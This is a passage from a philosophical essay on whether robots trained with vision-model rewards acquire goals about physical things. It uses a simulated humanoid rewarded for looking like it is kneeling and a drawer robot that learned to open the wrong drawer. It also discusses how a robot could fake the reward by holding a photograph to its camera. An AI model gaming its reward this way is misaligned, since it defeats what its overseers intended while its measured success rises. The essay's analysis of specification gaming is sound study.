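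It is also unclear whether the goal was for the humanoid to kneel or for the picture to look like kneeling. The simulated humanoid could not tamper with its camera, so kneeling was probably the only practical way to get a high score, and its history fits both goals. A robot that could hold a photograph of a kneeling robot in front of its camera might act differently depending on which goal it had. If it used the photograph, its goal was about the image. If someone else put the photograph there and the robot pushed it aside to check its own legs, that would be good evidence that its goal was about its legs. A reward based on one picture would not teach it to do this. More cameras or a touch sensor would make the result harder to fake, for the same reason that a state triggered through several senses is better explained by a dog than by any one dog-like look.

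Dretske's account gives a clearer answer for the drawer robot. Robometer rewarded the robot for opening either drawer, so the opening of a drawer reinforced its behavior. On this account, the robot acquired a goal about real drawers, though not quite the one in its instructions.

### Whether physical goals need sensorimotor grounding

None of these systems learned only by watching. The humanoid learned by moving, though only in a simulation, and the Franka arm's controller had also practiced in one. This supports the view that a system needs action, or records of action, to learn how to control a body. But the humanoid didn't learn which pose to aim for from its own movements. CLIP's vectors distinguished kneeling from standing, which CLIP had learned to do from captioned pictures.

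This is a problem for the argument from embodiment whether or not CLIP's vector for "kneeling" refers to kneeling. If it does, a state can be about something physical without having developed through sensorimotor engagement, and premise 2 is false. If it doesn't, a state that isn't about anything physical can still steer a body into a particular pose, so premise 1 is either false or true only in a sense of "goal" that has little to do with danger.

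The theories of desire differ on whether the goal belongs to the pair, the agent or the people who wrote the sentence, but not on what the body will do. Even if enactivists are right that a robot has no goals of its own, it can carry out a badly specified goal that somebody gave it. The drawer experiment shows how a robot can learn to do the wrong thing while its success rate rises.

A model that has learned only from pictures can supply only goals whose completion it can see. It could reward a robot for kneeling or opening a drawer, but not for filling an opaque flask if full and empty flasks looked the same and the pouring was out of view. A scale under the flask would provide the missing information.
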